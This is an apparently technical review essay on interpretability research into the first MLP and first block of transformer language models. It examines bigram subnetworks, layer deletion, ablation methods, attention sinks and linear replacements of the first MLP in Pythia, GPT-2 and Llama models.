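A plurality is a larger share than any other layer has, but it can be much less than half. At the last checkpoint of Pythia 1B, the 16 MLPs together held 82.1% of the subnetwork, which would be 5.1% each if divided equally, so a plurality could be only slightly more than that. Chang and Bergen describe a clear concentration, but they show the shares as a heat map and do not give a percentage for the first MLP, so it is unclear exactly how far its share exceeds the 4.2% expected by chance.

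At later checkpoints, more of the subnetwork's weights are in other layers, including attention layers, which hold 17.9% of the subnetwork at the last checkpoint. Attention layers make up a third of the weights that the search can choose from, so this share is about half of what random selection would give.

Bigram prediction needs no context, so it is odd that the subnetwork includes attention parameters. Of the 17.9% in attention, value and output matrices account for 11.6 percentage points and query and key matrices for 6.3, although the two groups are the same size in the full model. Query and key matrices only select positions, which is of little use for bigram prediction. Value and output matrices can process the current token, because attention includes the token's own position, so they may store some bigram information. Alternatively, the subnetwork may need them to keep its activations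 in a form that works with the trained unembedding matrix.

### The same location in a random model

At step 0, the first MLP already contains more of the bigram subnetwork's weights than any other part of the model. The search might therefore select the most weights from that layer in any model, regardless of what the model has learned.

Chang and Bergen ran controls that separate the trained embeddings (including the unembedding matrix) from the trained blocks. The table gives the correlation with bigram surprisals in each case. For the last column, they kept the trained embeddings and set all the attention and MLP weights to zero.

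| Model | Subnetwork of the trained model | Subnetwork of a random model | Subnetwork of random blocks with trained embeddings | Trained embeddings alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.964 | 0.787 | 0.965 | 0.305 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.987 | 0.896 | 0.986 | 0.628 |
| Retrained GPT-2 small | 0.987 | 0.759 | 0.974 | 0.680 |

In Pythia 1B, a search for a bigram subnetwork in an entirely random model reaches 0.896. Replacing only the embeddings with trained ones raises this to 0.986, practically the same as in the trained model. The blocks are still needed, because the embeddings alone give 0.628, but they can be random. Training the blocks makes no visible difference in either Pythia model and adds 0.013 in GPT-2 small.

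A correlation of 0.896 is limited evidence that a subnetwork has learned bigrams, because bigram and unigram surprisals are themselves correlated. A common token is usually likely after many different tokens. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, most of the models' initial progress towards the bigram distribution came from learning token frequencies. A subnetwork of a random model could also get part of its score by matching token frequencies.

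The search also has a lot of freedom in these controls. They all use λ = 0, so in Pythia 1B the search keeps about 400 million weights. Selecting suitable weights from so many random ones can achieve a lot without changing any of them. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* cites earlier findings that pruning alone was enough to make large networks produce correct behaviour. Its own experiments keep the blocks random and train only the embeddings, which already gives Transformers some capabilities. This closely parallels the patched-embedding control, but without the pruning.

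*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) uses a weaker method than the mask search, fitting a single direction in each model that should encode the frequency of every token. In untrained Pythia models, the fit is about as bad as a uniform distribution, but it becomes nearly perfect within a few thousand steps. Larger untrained models do slightly better than smaller ones because the regression has more dimensions to use. The random subnetworks also do better in larger models, with a correlation of 0.787 in Pythia 160M and 0.896 in Pythia 1B. Much of what the mask search finds at step 0 may therefore come from the number of weights it can choose among.

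The concentration at step 0 comes from searches with λ = 100, while the correlations in the table come from searches with no penalty. A sparse subnetwork is a much harder test because it has to produce bigrams with about 1.4 million weights rather than 400 million. Chang and Bergen find lower correlations at step 0 for subnetworks of a fixed size, but the embeddings are also random at that step. The published controls lack an important test, a sparse search through random blocks with trained embeddings, which would test whether training the blocks makes them better at producing bigrams.

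### Larger gradients in early layers

Chang and Bergen offer a tentative explanation for the bigram subnetwork's location at step 0. Pretraining and the mask search both use gradients to minimise a next-token cross-entropy. If early layers have larger gradients, both processes may favour them.

The effect on the search follows from its loss function. Let w be a weight, M its multiplier, and g the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to their product. The total loss then changes with M at the rate

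wg + λ/N

where N is the number of weights under the mask. Gradient descent raises M only when −wg is greater than λ/N, a threshold that is the same in every layer. If the weights in different layers are of similar size but the gradients are larger in early layers, more early weights will pass the threshold. This would happen whether or not pretraining had stored anything there.

Chang and Bergen cite *NormFormer* (Shleifer, Weston and Ott, 2021) as their evidence for larger gradients. Shleifer, Weston and Ott measured the gradients of the second MLP matrix (W₂) in several layers of a 12-layer language model with 125 million parameters, at the start of training. The model was Pre-LN, which means it normalises the input to each attention or MLP layer, as GPT-2 and Pythia do. Early layers received significantly larger gradients than later ones. In Post-LN models, which normalise the stream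 after adding each layer's output, the pattern was reversed.

*Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) derives the Pre-LN pattern. Each layer turns x into x + f(LN(x)), so backpropagation multiplies the gradient by 1 + f′, where f′ is the derivative of the added term. With random weights, f′ averages zero and is roughly independent of the gradient arriving from the layers above. Multiplying that gradient by f′ therefore gives a term that adds to the gradient's variance, so the variance cannot shrink on the way back to the first layer.

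*Mix-LN* (2024) describes another effect that develops during training. A Pre-LN layer normalises its input by dividing by the standard deviation of the residual stream. As this standard deviation grows, changes in the stream have less effect on what the layer adds to it, and the derivative of the whole layer approaches that of a layer that leaves the stream unchanged. This would help explain why deeper layers contribute less to learning.

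These results make the explanation plausible but don't establish it. The derivation predicts a gradual change from late layers to early ones and doesn't explain why the MLP in block 0 should stand out from the one in block 1. It also concerns gradients with respect to the residual stream, while the search depends on gradients with respect to individual weights. Shleifer and colleagues measured weight gradients, but for ordinary language modelling, not for a masked network imitating bigrams.

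Another possible reason is that the first MLP's input has the least noise. In an untrained Pythia, it receives only the token's embedding, whereas every later MLP also receives the outputs of random layers. Information that attention brings in from other positions is noise for a bigram prediction. The search can remove this noise by dropping attention weights, but it doesn't need to if it uses the first MLP. This can't be the full explanation either, because the retrained GPT-2 shows the same concentration even though its first MLP comes after an attention layer.

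Searching an untrained Post-LN model would be a good way to test whether gradient size or clean input determines the subnetwork's location. The search should select more weights from late layers if gradient size determines it, but should still select the most from the first MLP if clean input does. The checkpoint study can't distinguish between these explanations because all its models are Pre-LN.

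### The contribution of training

The controls suggest that training mainly adds the embeddings, at least when there is no limit on how many weights the search can keep. Studies show that the embeddings form early. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, followed the input embeddings of Pythia 12B through 153 checkpoints. Within 10,000 steps, distances between the vectors matched human ratings of word similarity about as well as they ever would. Frequent words settled first, while the vectors of rare words kept some trace of their random starting values.

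The unembedding matrix changes even sooner. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Read Out* that it reorganises between about steps 512 and 1,600 in three sizes of Pythia. They also trained simple classifiers to recognise 35 broad word categories, such as nouns for animals, from the rows of the matrix. In Pythia 160M, the median accuracy rose from chance (0.499) at step 0 to 0.874 at the end of pretraining, and all 35 categories were recognisable by step 1,000.

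Early in pretraining, the unembedding matrix lags behind the rest of the model. When He et al. decoded the final hidden states of Pythia 1B at step 256 with the unembedding matrix from step 1,000, the next-token loss fell by 1.50. Decoding the step 512 states with the same matrix lowered the loss by only 0.15. In small models trained from scratch, a higher learning rate for the unembedding matrix alone made it develop earlier but had little effect on the final loss.

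The subnetwork's fit peaks near step 4,000, but each search uses the embeddings of its own checkpoint, so the improvement from step 1,000 could reflect better embeddings, better blocks or both. Chang and Bergen inserted trained embeddings only into random models. Inserting them at every checkpoint would show how much of the rise comes from the blocks. It could also help explain the later decline, since the embeddings keep changing throughout training.

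Removing the bigram subnetwork damaged the trained model far more than removing random weights did. The random sets had as many weights in each layer as the subnetwork, so the comparison shows only which weights within a layer matter, not whether the first MLP matters more than other layers. The overlap between bigram and optimal subnetworks has the same limitation, because its chance level also held the distribution across layers fixed. The rotation of the residual stream in the first block is better evidence about location, since it appears in the full trained models without any search for a subnetwork.

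Training seems to give certain weights in the first MLP an important role in next-token prediction. But the bigram subnetwork is already concentrated in that layer before the first training step, and the main change during training is that it spreads to other layers. The checkpoint study therefore does not support the stronger claim that training moves bigram prediction into the first MLP.

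## What happens when the first layer is deleted

Chang and Bergen's controls couldn't show whether the first MLP matters more than other layers, but deleting each layer in turn allows a direct comparison. Lad and colleagues did this with 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, ranging from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They use "layer" to mean a whole block, so each deletion removed an attention layer and an MLP together. They set the output of one block at a time to zero, ran the model on a million tokens of the Pile, and compared its predictions with the intact model's.

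Most blocks were dispensable. When a middle block was deleted without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. Deleting block 0, however, ruined every model, regardless of size or family. All of these models were fully trained, so finding out when they start to depend on block 0 requires repeating the deletion on checkpoints saved during training.

Lad and colleagues also ran two neighbouring blocks in the opposite order. In the middle of the model, this did less damage than deleting one of them, but running block 1 before block 0 was catastrophic. This swap removes no weights. It only changes the inputs, so that block 1 receives raw embeddings and block 0 receives a stream that block 1 has already changed. A model can therefore fail just because its blocks get the wrong kind of input.

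After either change to block 0, the model's predictions had very high entropy, which means they were spread over many tokens. Such predictions are appropriate when a model has no information about its input, but noise from later blocks could also produce them. Comparing the damaged model's output with overall token frequencies would help tell these explanations apart, since those frequencies are the best possible prediction without information about the text.

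Deleting a whole block doesn't show whether its attention layer or its MLP is responsible for the effect. An earlier version of the paper, with 11 models, also reports ablations of single components in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B. It draws no conclusion from them about block 0, only that in the final layers, removing the MLP changed the predictions more than removing attention did.

*More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) removed only MLPs, three layers at a time, in Gemma 4, which takes images as well as text. Zeroing the MLPs of layers 4–6 at image tokens raised the loss on 80 test answers by 0.621, compared with 0.011 for layers 13–15. This resembles the pattern seen when whole blocks are removed. But zeroing the MLPs of layers 19–21 raised the loss by only 0.044 when done at image tokens and by 0.678 when done at text tokens, so how dispensable an MLP seems can depend heavily on the kind of token.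 The experiment covers one task and doesn't include the first MLP.

### The four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues explain the uneven damage by dividing a model's computation into four stages.

1. Detokenization combines nearby tokens into words and names. Attention in early layers goes mostly to the preceding few tokens.
2. Feature engineering builds up meaning from context. Simple classifiers that judge whether "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences are most accurate on activations from the middle layers.
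3. Prediction ensembling turns these features into candidates for the next token. Neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens appear around the midpoint and are most common about 85% of the way through the model.
4. Residual sharpening removes features and candidates that the model no longer needs. Neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens are most common in the last layers.

The evidence for the stages is mostly about what tends to occur at each depth, and the boundaries between stages are gradual. The damage from deleting block 0 is also weak evidence for the first stage, detokenization. Lad and colleagues list extreme sensitivity to deletion as a sign of detokenization, but they attribute block 0's own sensitivity to a step that comes before tokens are combined.

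### The first block as an extended embedding

Lad and colleagues take this damage as evidence that block 0 belongs with the embedding. In their reading, the block converts each token from the embedding table's format into the one the rest of the model uses. They add that without block 0 the later layers are blind to the current token. But deleting the block leaves the raw embedding in the residual stream, so this would be true only if the later layers couldn't read the token in that form.

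The idea goes back to research on circuits, which are small sets of components that together produce a particular behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured success by subtracting the repeated name's score from the correct name's score. The difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

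Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation. They took the averages from sentences with the same wording but three unrelated names. The replacement vector therefore still marked the position as a name but no longer identified the name.

Removing any one of the later MLPs in this way had little effect, but removing the first reversed the sign of the score difference, so the model gave the wrong name the higher score. The embedding of "Mary" was still in the residual stream, so the layers that do this task must depend on what the first MLP computes from it.

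A model that couldn't tell the names apart would have an average difference of about zero. A negative difference means that the model systematically preferred the repeated name, so it still had some information about the names. Wang and colleagues also removed all eleven later MLPs together, which lowered the difference to −1.1, about the same as removing the first one alone. The later MLPs are therefore also necessary as a group, and the first stands out because no other MLP can take its place.

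Another of their tests supports the idea of a translation more directly. The circuit's "name mover" heads, in blocks 9 and 10, copy a name from earlier in the sentence into the prediction. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name just after the first MLP, passed it straight through one of these heads, and converted the output into token scores. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. After block 0, names are in a format that heads nine or ten blocks later can copy.

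### The effective embedding

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, which stops the model from repeating words too readily. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that token's score, which leaves more probability for "war".

To analyse the head from its weights alone, they needed a typical vector for each token in the vocabulary. They skipped the attention layer in block 0 and ran the first MLP directly on each token's embedding. They call the output the effective embedding and write it as MLP₀(W_E), where W_E is the embedding matrix. Because no attention is involved, it depends only on the token itself.

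The effect of attending to each token is then given by the product

W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E)

where W_OV combines the head's value and output matrices and W_U is the unembedding matrix. Each column shows how attending to one token changes the scores of all the others and of the token itself. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten whose scores fell the most. A similar product for the head's queries and keys tests what it looks for. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, a prediction of a token matched that same token's effective embedding better than any other.

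McDougall and colleagues chose the first MLP as the end point because of an experiment in which they subtracted the raw token embedding from the residual stream immediately after the first MLP added its output. The loss on 3,000 web documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. GPT-2 small works just as well without the raw embedding after block 0, so its first block seems to replace the embedding more than extend it.

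This may not be true of other models. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so any of the raw embedding that remains at the end directly raises the score of the current token, which is rarely the right prediction. Pythia uses separate matrices, so it benefits less from removing the embedding. The subtraction also left the output of the first attention layer in place, and this can include a copy of the current token because each token can attend to itself.

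The effective embedding is also only an approximation of what later layers receive. McDougall and colleagues took cases where head 10.7 was most useful and replaced each vector it was attending to with that vector's component along the effective embedding. The head's attention to those tokens fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. Attention fell by only 0.06 when they instead used a direction taken from the stream just before block 10, in a run where each token could attend only to itself and the start of the text. Blocks 1 to 9 therefore continue to change a token's representation even without context, which a single translation step in block 0 would not explain.

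### Lost information and misleading replacements

Lad and colleagues used zero ablation, so some of the damage they found may come from the zeros rather than from the lost information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* calls the loss of information "deletion" and any misleading effect of the replacement value "spoofing". Spoofing can make later layers treat the input as a different one or put them in a state that never occurred in training.

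A constant output carries no information about the input, so every constant deletes the same amount of information. The damage from the least harmful constant is therefore an upper limit on the damage from deletion, and any additional damage from another constant must come from spoofing. The paper finds this best constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. The table shows the results for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, averaged over its 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. Damage is the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions.

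| Replacement for the component's output | Average damage | Damage from the best constant as a share of this (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Output from another input | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean output | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Best constant | 0.0035 | 100% |

Spoofing accounts for about nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation of a typical component, and two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found a practical consequence: when a model was cut down to the parts that one task requires, zero ablation meant keeping more components to maintain performance.

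These averages don't show how much of the damage from deleting the first MLP is spoofing, because the first MLP is not a typical component. Its output is large and every later layer receives it, so zeroing it could be especially misleading. It could also carry more information than most components.

The first MLP is still important under mean ablation, at least in small models. Wang and colleagues' result is one example. Another is *TinySQL* (2025), which mean-ablated MLPs in small models that turn questions into database queries. The first layer played a major role in all of the models, although the second layer was also important on the most complex queries. The damage from removing the first MLP is therefore not just a side effect of using zeros. It is an open question how much damage would remain if the MLP's output were replaced with the best constant.

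### The first attention layer

Much of the damage from deleting block 0 may come from losing its attention layer. Kim, Na and colleagues (2025), in *First Attentions Last*, removed one attention layer at a time and left all the MLPs in place. In three sizes of GPT-2, removing the first attention layer raised perplexity far more than removing any later one. They found the same in larger models.

| Model | Perplexity of the intact model | First attention layer removed | One later attention layer removed (average) |
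|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.39 | 34.37 | 4.37 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 1.80 | 4.56 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 25.12 | 40.94 | 24.75 |

The last figure for Llama 2 is suspicious because it implies that removing a typical attention layer makes the model much better. The other two models show the pattern more reliably. Removing the first attention layer raised the loss by about 1.5 in Llama 2, 0.9 in CodeLlama and 0.5 in the vision model. The damage is serious, but these models still predict far better than chance.

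Kim and colleagues also trained new versions of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters in which every MLP receives the first attention layer's output. When they added that output to the usual connections, perplexity fell from 17.75 to 17.24. In a separate comparison, reusing the output of a later attention layer worked less well. The first attention layer's output therefore seems to be useful throughout the model.

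The indirect-object circuit shows some of what deleting the first layer might remove. Heads 0.1 and 0.10, both in the first attention layer, help detect that a name has already appeared. After Wang and colleagues removed 0.10 and a similar head in block 3 from the circuit, the score difference was 1.90. Removing 0.1 as well lowered it to 0.60. These heads help compare two positions, which is not a token-level transformation, so treating block 0 as an extended embedding leaves out part of what it does.

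Kim and colleagues never removed an MLP, so their experiment can't show whether the first attention layer matters more than the first MLP. The effects of the two are also hard to separate in GPT-2 and Llama, because the MLP runs after attention. Removing the attention layer gives the MLP a kind of input it never received in training, and some of the damage may come from how the MLP responds to it.

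Leaving out a layer is also the same as zero ablation, so it carries the same risk of spoofing. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) studies a model that continues sequences of numbers and reports that mean-ablating the first layer's heads raised the squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002. Mean-ablating the first attention layer of a language model would show how much of Kim and colleagues' result comes from information that varies with the text.

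### Attention sinks

Some of the damage may be unrelated to the tokens' content. In many language models, attention heads direct a large share of their attention to the first position in the text, whatever token is there, a pattern called an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, traced how the sink forms in the first two blocks of Llama 3.1 8B. The process begins with attention. Position zero can attend only to itself, whereas every later position takes an average over several tokens, and averaging different vectors tends to shorten the result. Peng and colleagues model this with value vectors of length 1 that all have cosine similarity α with one shared direction. If the attention weights are pᵢ, the expected squared length of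 the attention output is

α² + (1 − α²) Σ pᵢ²

At position zero, the only attention weight is 1, so the squared length is 1. With α = 0.5 and equal attention to ten tokens, the squared length falls to 0.325. The measured lengths in Llama's first attention layer also fall, from 0.87 at position zero to 0.59 at position 64.

MLPs then detect the difference and amplify it. By the end of block 1, the vector at position zero is very long and points in almost the same direction for every text, so later heads can easily recognise it. The strong amplification happens only after block 0, so the first MLP isn't the main source of the large vector in this model. But deleting block 0 also removes the attention layer that marks position zero, which could prevent the sink from forming properly and disturb heads throughout the model.

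Removing the sink doesn't always do the model serious harm. In Mistral 7B, the sink depends on a special start-of-text token. When Peng and colleagues left this token out, the share of heads giving position zero more than 30% of their attention fell from 87% to 2%, and the model's loss fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. Mistral is unusual, however, because it was trained with attention limited to a window of recent tokens. In long texts the first token falls outside that window, so the model had to learn to work without it. Llama forms its sink even without the start token, so the same test can't show how much Llama depends on the sink.

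Removing a few neurons from the MLPs can also ruin a model. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for the fewest neurons whose removal makes a model collapse. Zeroing four neurons in Llama 3.2 1B raised its perplexity from 17.74 to 1.58 million. Across 21 models, such neurons were concentrated in the outer layers, mostly in the matrix that projects the MLP's output back to the width of the residual stream. Four neurons can hardly store the identities of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary, so a collapse alone is not evidence that a model has lost its information about tokens.

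The two collapses look different. A uniform guess over Llama's vocabulary would have a perplexity of about 128,000. The damaged model's perplexity was 1.58 million, so it must have been putting a lot of probability on wrong tokens. Deleting block 0 instead gave spread-out predictions, which suggests that something other than the loss of a few critical neurons was involved.

### Experiments that separate the explanations

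Deleting block 0 removes the first MLP's output, the first attention layer's output and the marking of position zero, and it gives every later block unfamiliar input. The size of the damage can't show which of these changes matters most, and repeating the deletion in more models doesn't help. Swapping blocks 0 and 1 has the same problem.

Wang and colleagues' mean ablation of the first MLP is much more specific. They averaged separately for each sentence template, and every template begins with a fixed word, such as "When" or "After". Since position zero can attend only to itself, the average there should equal the original output, and the ablation should leave the attention sink intact. The first attention layer also still adds its usual output to the residual stream. The ablation mainly removes the differences between names, between places and between objects. The reversal in the model's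 preference is therefore the strongest evidence here that later layers need token-specific information from the first MLP.

This ablation result comes from one task in one small model, and it has two other possible explanations. Replacing the MLP's output with an average over many names may itself disrupt later layers, particularly when that average is combined with the embedding of a specific name. GPT-2's first MLP also receives the output of attention heads 0.1 and 0.10, so the ablation may remove information about repeated names that the MLP had only passed on.

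Pythia would avoid the second problem because its first MLP receives only the current token. This also means the MLP can't treat position zero differently, unless the text begins with a special token that appears nowhere else. Replacing the MLP's output with the best constant, while leaving block 0's attention in place, would show how much worse the model performs without the token-level transformation, with little interference from attention or sinks. The measured drop would still reflect everything the MLP does to a token, including any part that a linear map could do equally well.

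## What happens when the first MLP is replaced by a linear map

Replacing the first MLP's output with a constant removes everything the layer does to a token. A milder test replaces the layer with the affine map Wx + b that best approximates it. If the first MLP only rotated and rescaled each token's embedding into the format that later layers use, the model's predictions would hardly change.

### Fitting the substitute

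The researcher runs text through the intact model and saves the MLP's input x and output y at every position. They then fit a linear map Wx + b by least squares, minimising the sum of ‖Wx + b − y‖² over those positions. At a width of 768, as in GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M, the map has 590,592 parameters, an eighth as many as the MLP. The researcher replaces the MLP with the map, leaves all other weights unchanged and measures perplexity on text not used for the fit.

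Mean ablation is the special case in which W is zero. The substitute keeps whatever a linear map can reproduce, so a small rise in perplexity means that the model can do without the layer's nonlinearity, not that it can do without the whole layer.

GPT-2 small depends on its first MLP, but that MLP hardly needs to be nonlinear. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) found that rounding the MLP's weights to two bits each changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 1.1, compared with 4.7 for the first attention layer. Mean ablation of the MLP had also reversed the model's choice between names. But *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) found that replacing it with a linear map raised perplexity only from 64.25 to about 66.9, an increase of 0.04 in the loss. KL divergence and the increase in loss are not identical measures, but the gap between 1.1 and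 0.04 is large.

A large rise in perplexity is harder to interpret, because least squares minimises the error in the layer's output, not the model's loss, and a different linear map might do less damage. The rise is therefore an upper limit on how much the model needs the nonlinearity. Whipp tested this in block 1 of llama-160m, a small model with the Llama architecture. The linear map initially raised perplexity by 16.2 points. After 200 steps of training on the model's loss, the version with the linear map was 5.6 points below the original model, while the version with the original MLP, given the same extra training, was 16.0 points below. The gap between the two versions shrank from 16.2 to 10.4 points.

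A poorly trained linear map can also make a nearly linear layer look strongly nonlinear. In block 1 of GPT-2, a linear map trained by gradient descent explained only about 25% of the variance in the MLP's output after 3,000 steps, while the exact solution explained 95%. Gradient descent is very slow here because some directions in the activations vary far more than others.

### The cost in GPT-2 Large and Pythia

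In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) computed the maps directly from 10,000 tokens of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with a small penalty on large coefficients. The table gives the results for block 0.

| Model | Width | Perplexity of the intact model | Perplexity with a linear first MLP | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 30.6 | 31.1 | 1.77% |
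| Pythia 160M | 768 | 45.1 | 52.7 | 16.9% |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 29.5 | 32.3 | 9.5% |
| Pythia 1B | 2,048 | 23.2 | 29.5 | 27.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2,560 | 17.7 | 108.5 | 513% |

Pythia relies more on the nonlinearity of its first MLP than GPT-2 Large does. But Pythia 2.8B is the only model in which replacing the first MLP raised perplexity more than replacing any other. In Pythia 160M, replacing the MLP in block 2 raised perplexity by 117.9%, seven times as much as in block 0. In Pythia 1B, the increase was slightly larger for block 2 than for block 0, and in Pythia 410M it was three times as large for block 6 as for block 0. Balogh tested only five or six blocks in each of these three models, so replacing others could raise perplexity even more. In GPT-2 Large, which Balogh tested in full, replacing an MLP never raised perplexity by more than 3.7%.

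Balogh's introduction also calls linearising the first layer of GPT-2 Medium "catastrophic" and says this pattern holds across model sizes. However, the tests on GPT-2 Medium began at block 1, so they did not cover the first MLP. The 1.77% for GPT-2 Large and Whipp's 4% for GPT-2 small contradict the general claim.

The jump from 27% to 513% between the two largest Pythia models may come partly from how the linear map was fitted. The input to Pythia's first MLP depends only on the current token, so repeated tokens add no new examples. A sample of 10,000 tokens probably contains two or three thousand distinct ones, and at a width of 2,560 the map has 2,561 coefficients per output. With these numbers so close, least squares can match the sampled tokens almost perfectly and still be far off on others. Balogh's penalty may be too weak to prevent this.

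Later blocks don't have this problem because context varies their inputs even when the token is the same. Block 0 of GPT-2 Large doesn't have it either, because position vectors and attention vary the input there. A fit on all 50,304 items in Pythia's vocabulary, weighted by how often each occurs, would show how much of the 513% comes from the MLP's nonlinearity. Without that fit, the figure is weak evidence that the first MLP suddenly becomes much more nonlinear between 1 and 2.8 billion parameters.

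Balogh also trained small classifiers, or gates, to choose between the linear map and the original MLP at each position. Balogh concludes from tests on GPT-2 Medium that the need for nonlinearity depends on the context and can't be predicted from the token. That conclusion can't apply in the same way to Pythia's first MLP, where a gate has no context to use and so amounts to a fixed list of tokens that can take the linear map. The best gate for Pythia 1B sent 8.2% of positions to the linear map and raised perplexity by 0.13%. The best gate for GPT-2 Large sent 53.5% of positions to the linear map and raised perplexity by 0.43%.

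### Good fits that damage the model

Whipp replaced the MLP in each of the 12 blocks of GPT-2 small, Pythia 160M and llama-160m, using a different set of Wikipedia text, WikiText-2. For each block, Whipp also measured how much of the variance in the MLP's output the linear map explained on held-out tokens:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the map) / (squared error of always predicting the mean)

| Model | Variance explained in block 0 (R²) | Median R² of a single output dimension | Directions the map needs | Rise in perplexity (points) |
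|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.79 | 0.63 | 202 | 2.6 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.92 | 0.89 | 376 | 52 |
| llama-160m | 0.96 | 0.68 | 193 | 76 |

The more closely the linear map fits the first MLP, the more perplexity rises when the map replaces it. In llama-160m, the map explains 96% of the variance, yet perplexity rises from 41 to 117. Whipp got almost the same result for this model on the text of *Moby-Dick*, with 95% of the variance explained and a rise of 72 points.

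Part of the explanation is that R² measures error relative to the variance of the output, so if most of that variance lies along one direction, a map that gets that direction right will score well. In block 2 of GPT-2 small, the map has an R² of 0.996, but a single direction accounts for almost all of this, and the median output dimension has an R² of only 0.16. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) reports that the error vector in the same model had an average length of 10.9 in block 0 and 11.4 in block 2. The absolute errors were therefore about equal, even though R² is much lower in block 0.

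Outliers of this kind don't explain the result for Pythia's first MLP. The median R² across its output dimensions is 0.89, and the linear map needs 376 directions to reach 90% of its full fit. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the largest component of Pythia 160M's residual stream holds 9.8% of the variance after block 0, compared with 92.7% after block 3. In llama-160m, the gap between the overall R² and the median is wider, which suggests that a few high-variance dimensions make the fit look better than it is.

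Later layers can also depend heavily on a small part of the variance. Salfati projected GPT-2's residual stream onto its highest-variance directions in blocks 3 to 8. Keeping about 99.9% of the variance still raised perplexity from 47 to 145, and keeping about 95% raised it to 3,441. Whipp's experiments show a similar effect in the first MLP of llama-160m. Adding a small term, which multiplies pairs of input features, to the linear map improved R² by only 0.002 but reduced the damage by over two-fifths, from 76 points to 43.

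Averaging over tokens may also hide errors. R² includes every occurrence of each token, so a good fit for commas and words like " the" can outweigh bad fits for thousands of rare words. In Pythia, the linear map that replaces the first MLP makes the same error every time a given token appears, and that error is passed to all later blocks.

A linear map can also fit an MLP poorly and still replace it with little harm. In two later blocks of TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), linear maps explained only 4–7% of the variance, but replacing either MLP raised perplexity by no more than 5.1 points from a base of 19.8. A high R² is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a harmless replacement, and the change in perplexity is a better guide to whether a layer's nonlinearity matters to the model.

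### Two results for Pythia 160M

Balogh and Whipp report very different results for replacing the first MLP of Pythia 160M with a linear map. Balogh reports a 16.9% increase from a base of 45.1, or 7.6 points, while Whipp reports an increase of 52 points.

The choice of text probably doesn't explain the difference between the two studies. WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 have the same test articles, although the two studies may have used different parts of them. Whipp's R² values for Pythia's blocks also followed nearly the same pattern on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles.

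A different base perplexity could explain some of the gap, because the same percentage increase adds more points to a higher base. Whipp used windows of only 128 tokens, which raises perplexity by giving the model less context. But 52 points would be a 16.9% increase only if the base were about 308. GPT-2 small had a base of 64 in the same setup, and if Pythia's was similar, the increase was about 80%.

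In block 2, Balogh's increase of 117.9% equals 53 points, close to Whipp's 56. Because the two studies nearly agree on this MLP but differ by a factor of seven on another in the same model, a general difference in setup is even less likely to explain the gap.

Something about block 0 must be responsible, most plausibly the fit. Whipp's survey used about 15,000 tokens per block, with a fifth held out, and no penalty on large coefficients. Balogh used 10,000 tokens and a small penalty. In block 0, both samples would have contained only a few thousand distinct inputs, so the maps could differ considerably on words that were rare or missing. The penalty might also have kept Balogh's map from making extreme errors on those words. An error in either study's code is possible too. Fitting on the whole vocabulary would help here as well, because the map would no longer depend on which tokens were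 sampled. Both studies suggest that linearising this MLP does more harm in Pythia 160M than in GPT-2, but the size of the effect is still uncertain.

### Parallel blocks as an explanation

Balogh suggests that the difference between GPT-2 and Pythia comes mainly from how their blocks are wired. Balogh argues that the MLP in a parallel block like Pythia's has to do more nonlinear work because it doesn't receive the output of that block's attention.

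Falcon-7B, another model with parallel blocks, seems to fit this account. In *Accelerating Large Language Models through Partially Linear Feed-Forward Network*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) approximated the nonlinear function in each of the model's MLP neurons with a straight line over the range that covers 85% of the neuron's inputs. The error was about ten times larger in the first layer than in the second. However, this is an absolute error at the level of neurons, so it could partly reflect the scale of the inputs, and it doesn't show how much the model's predictions would suffer.

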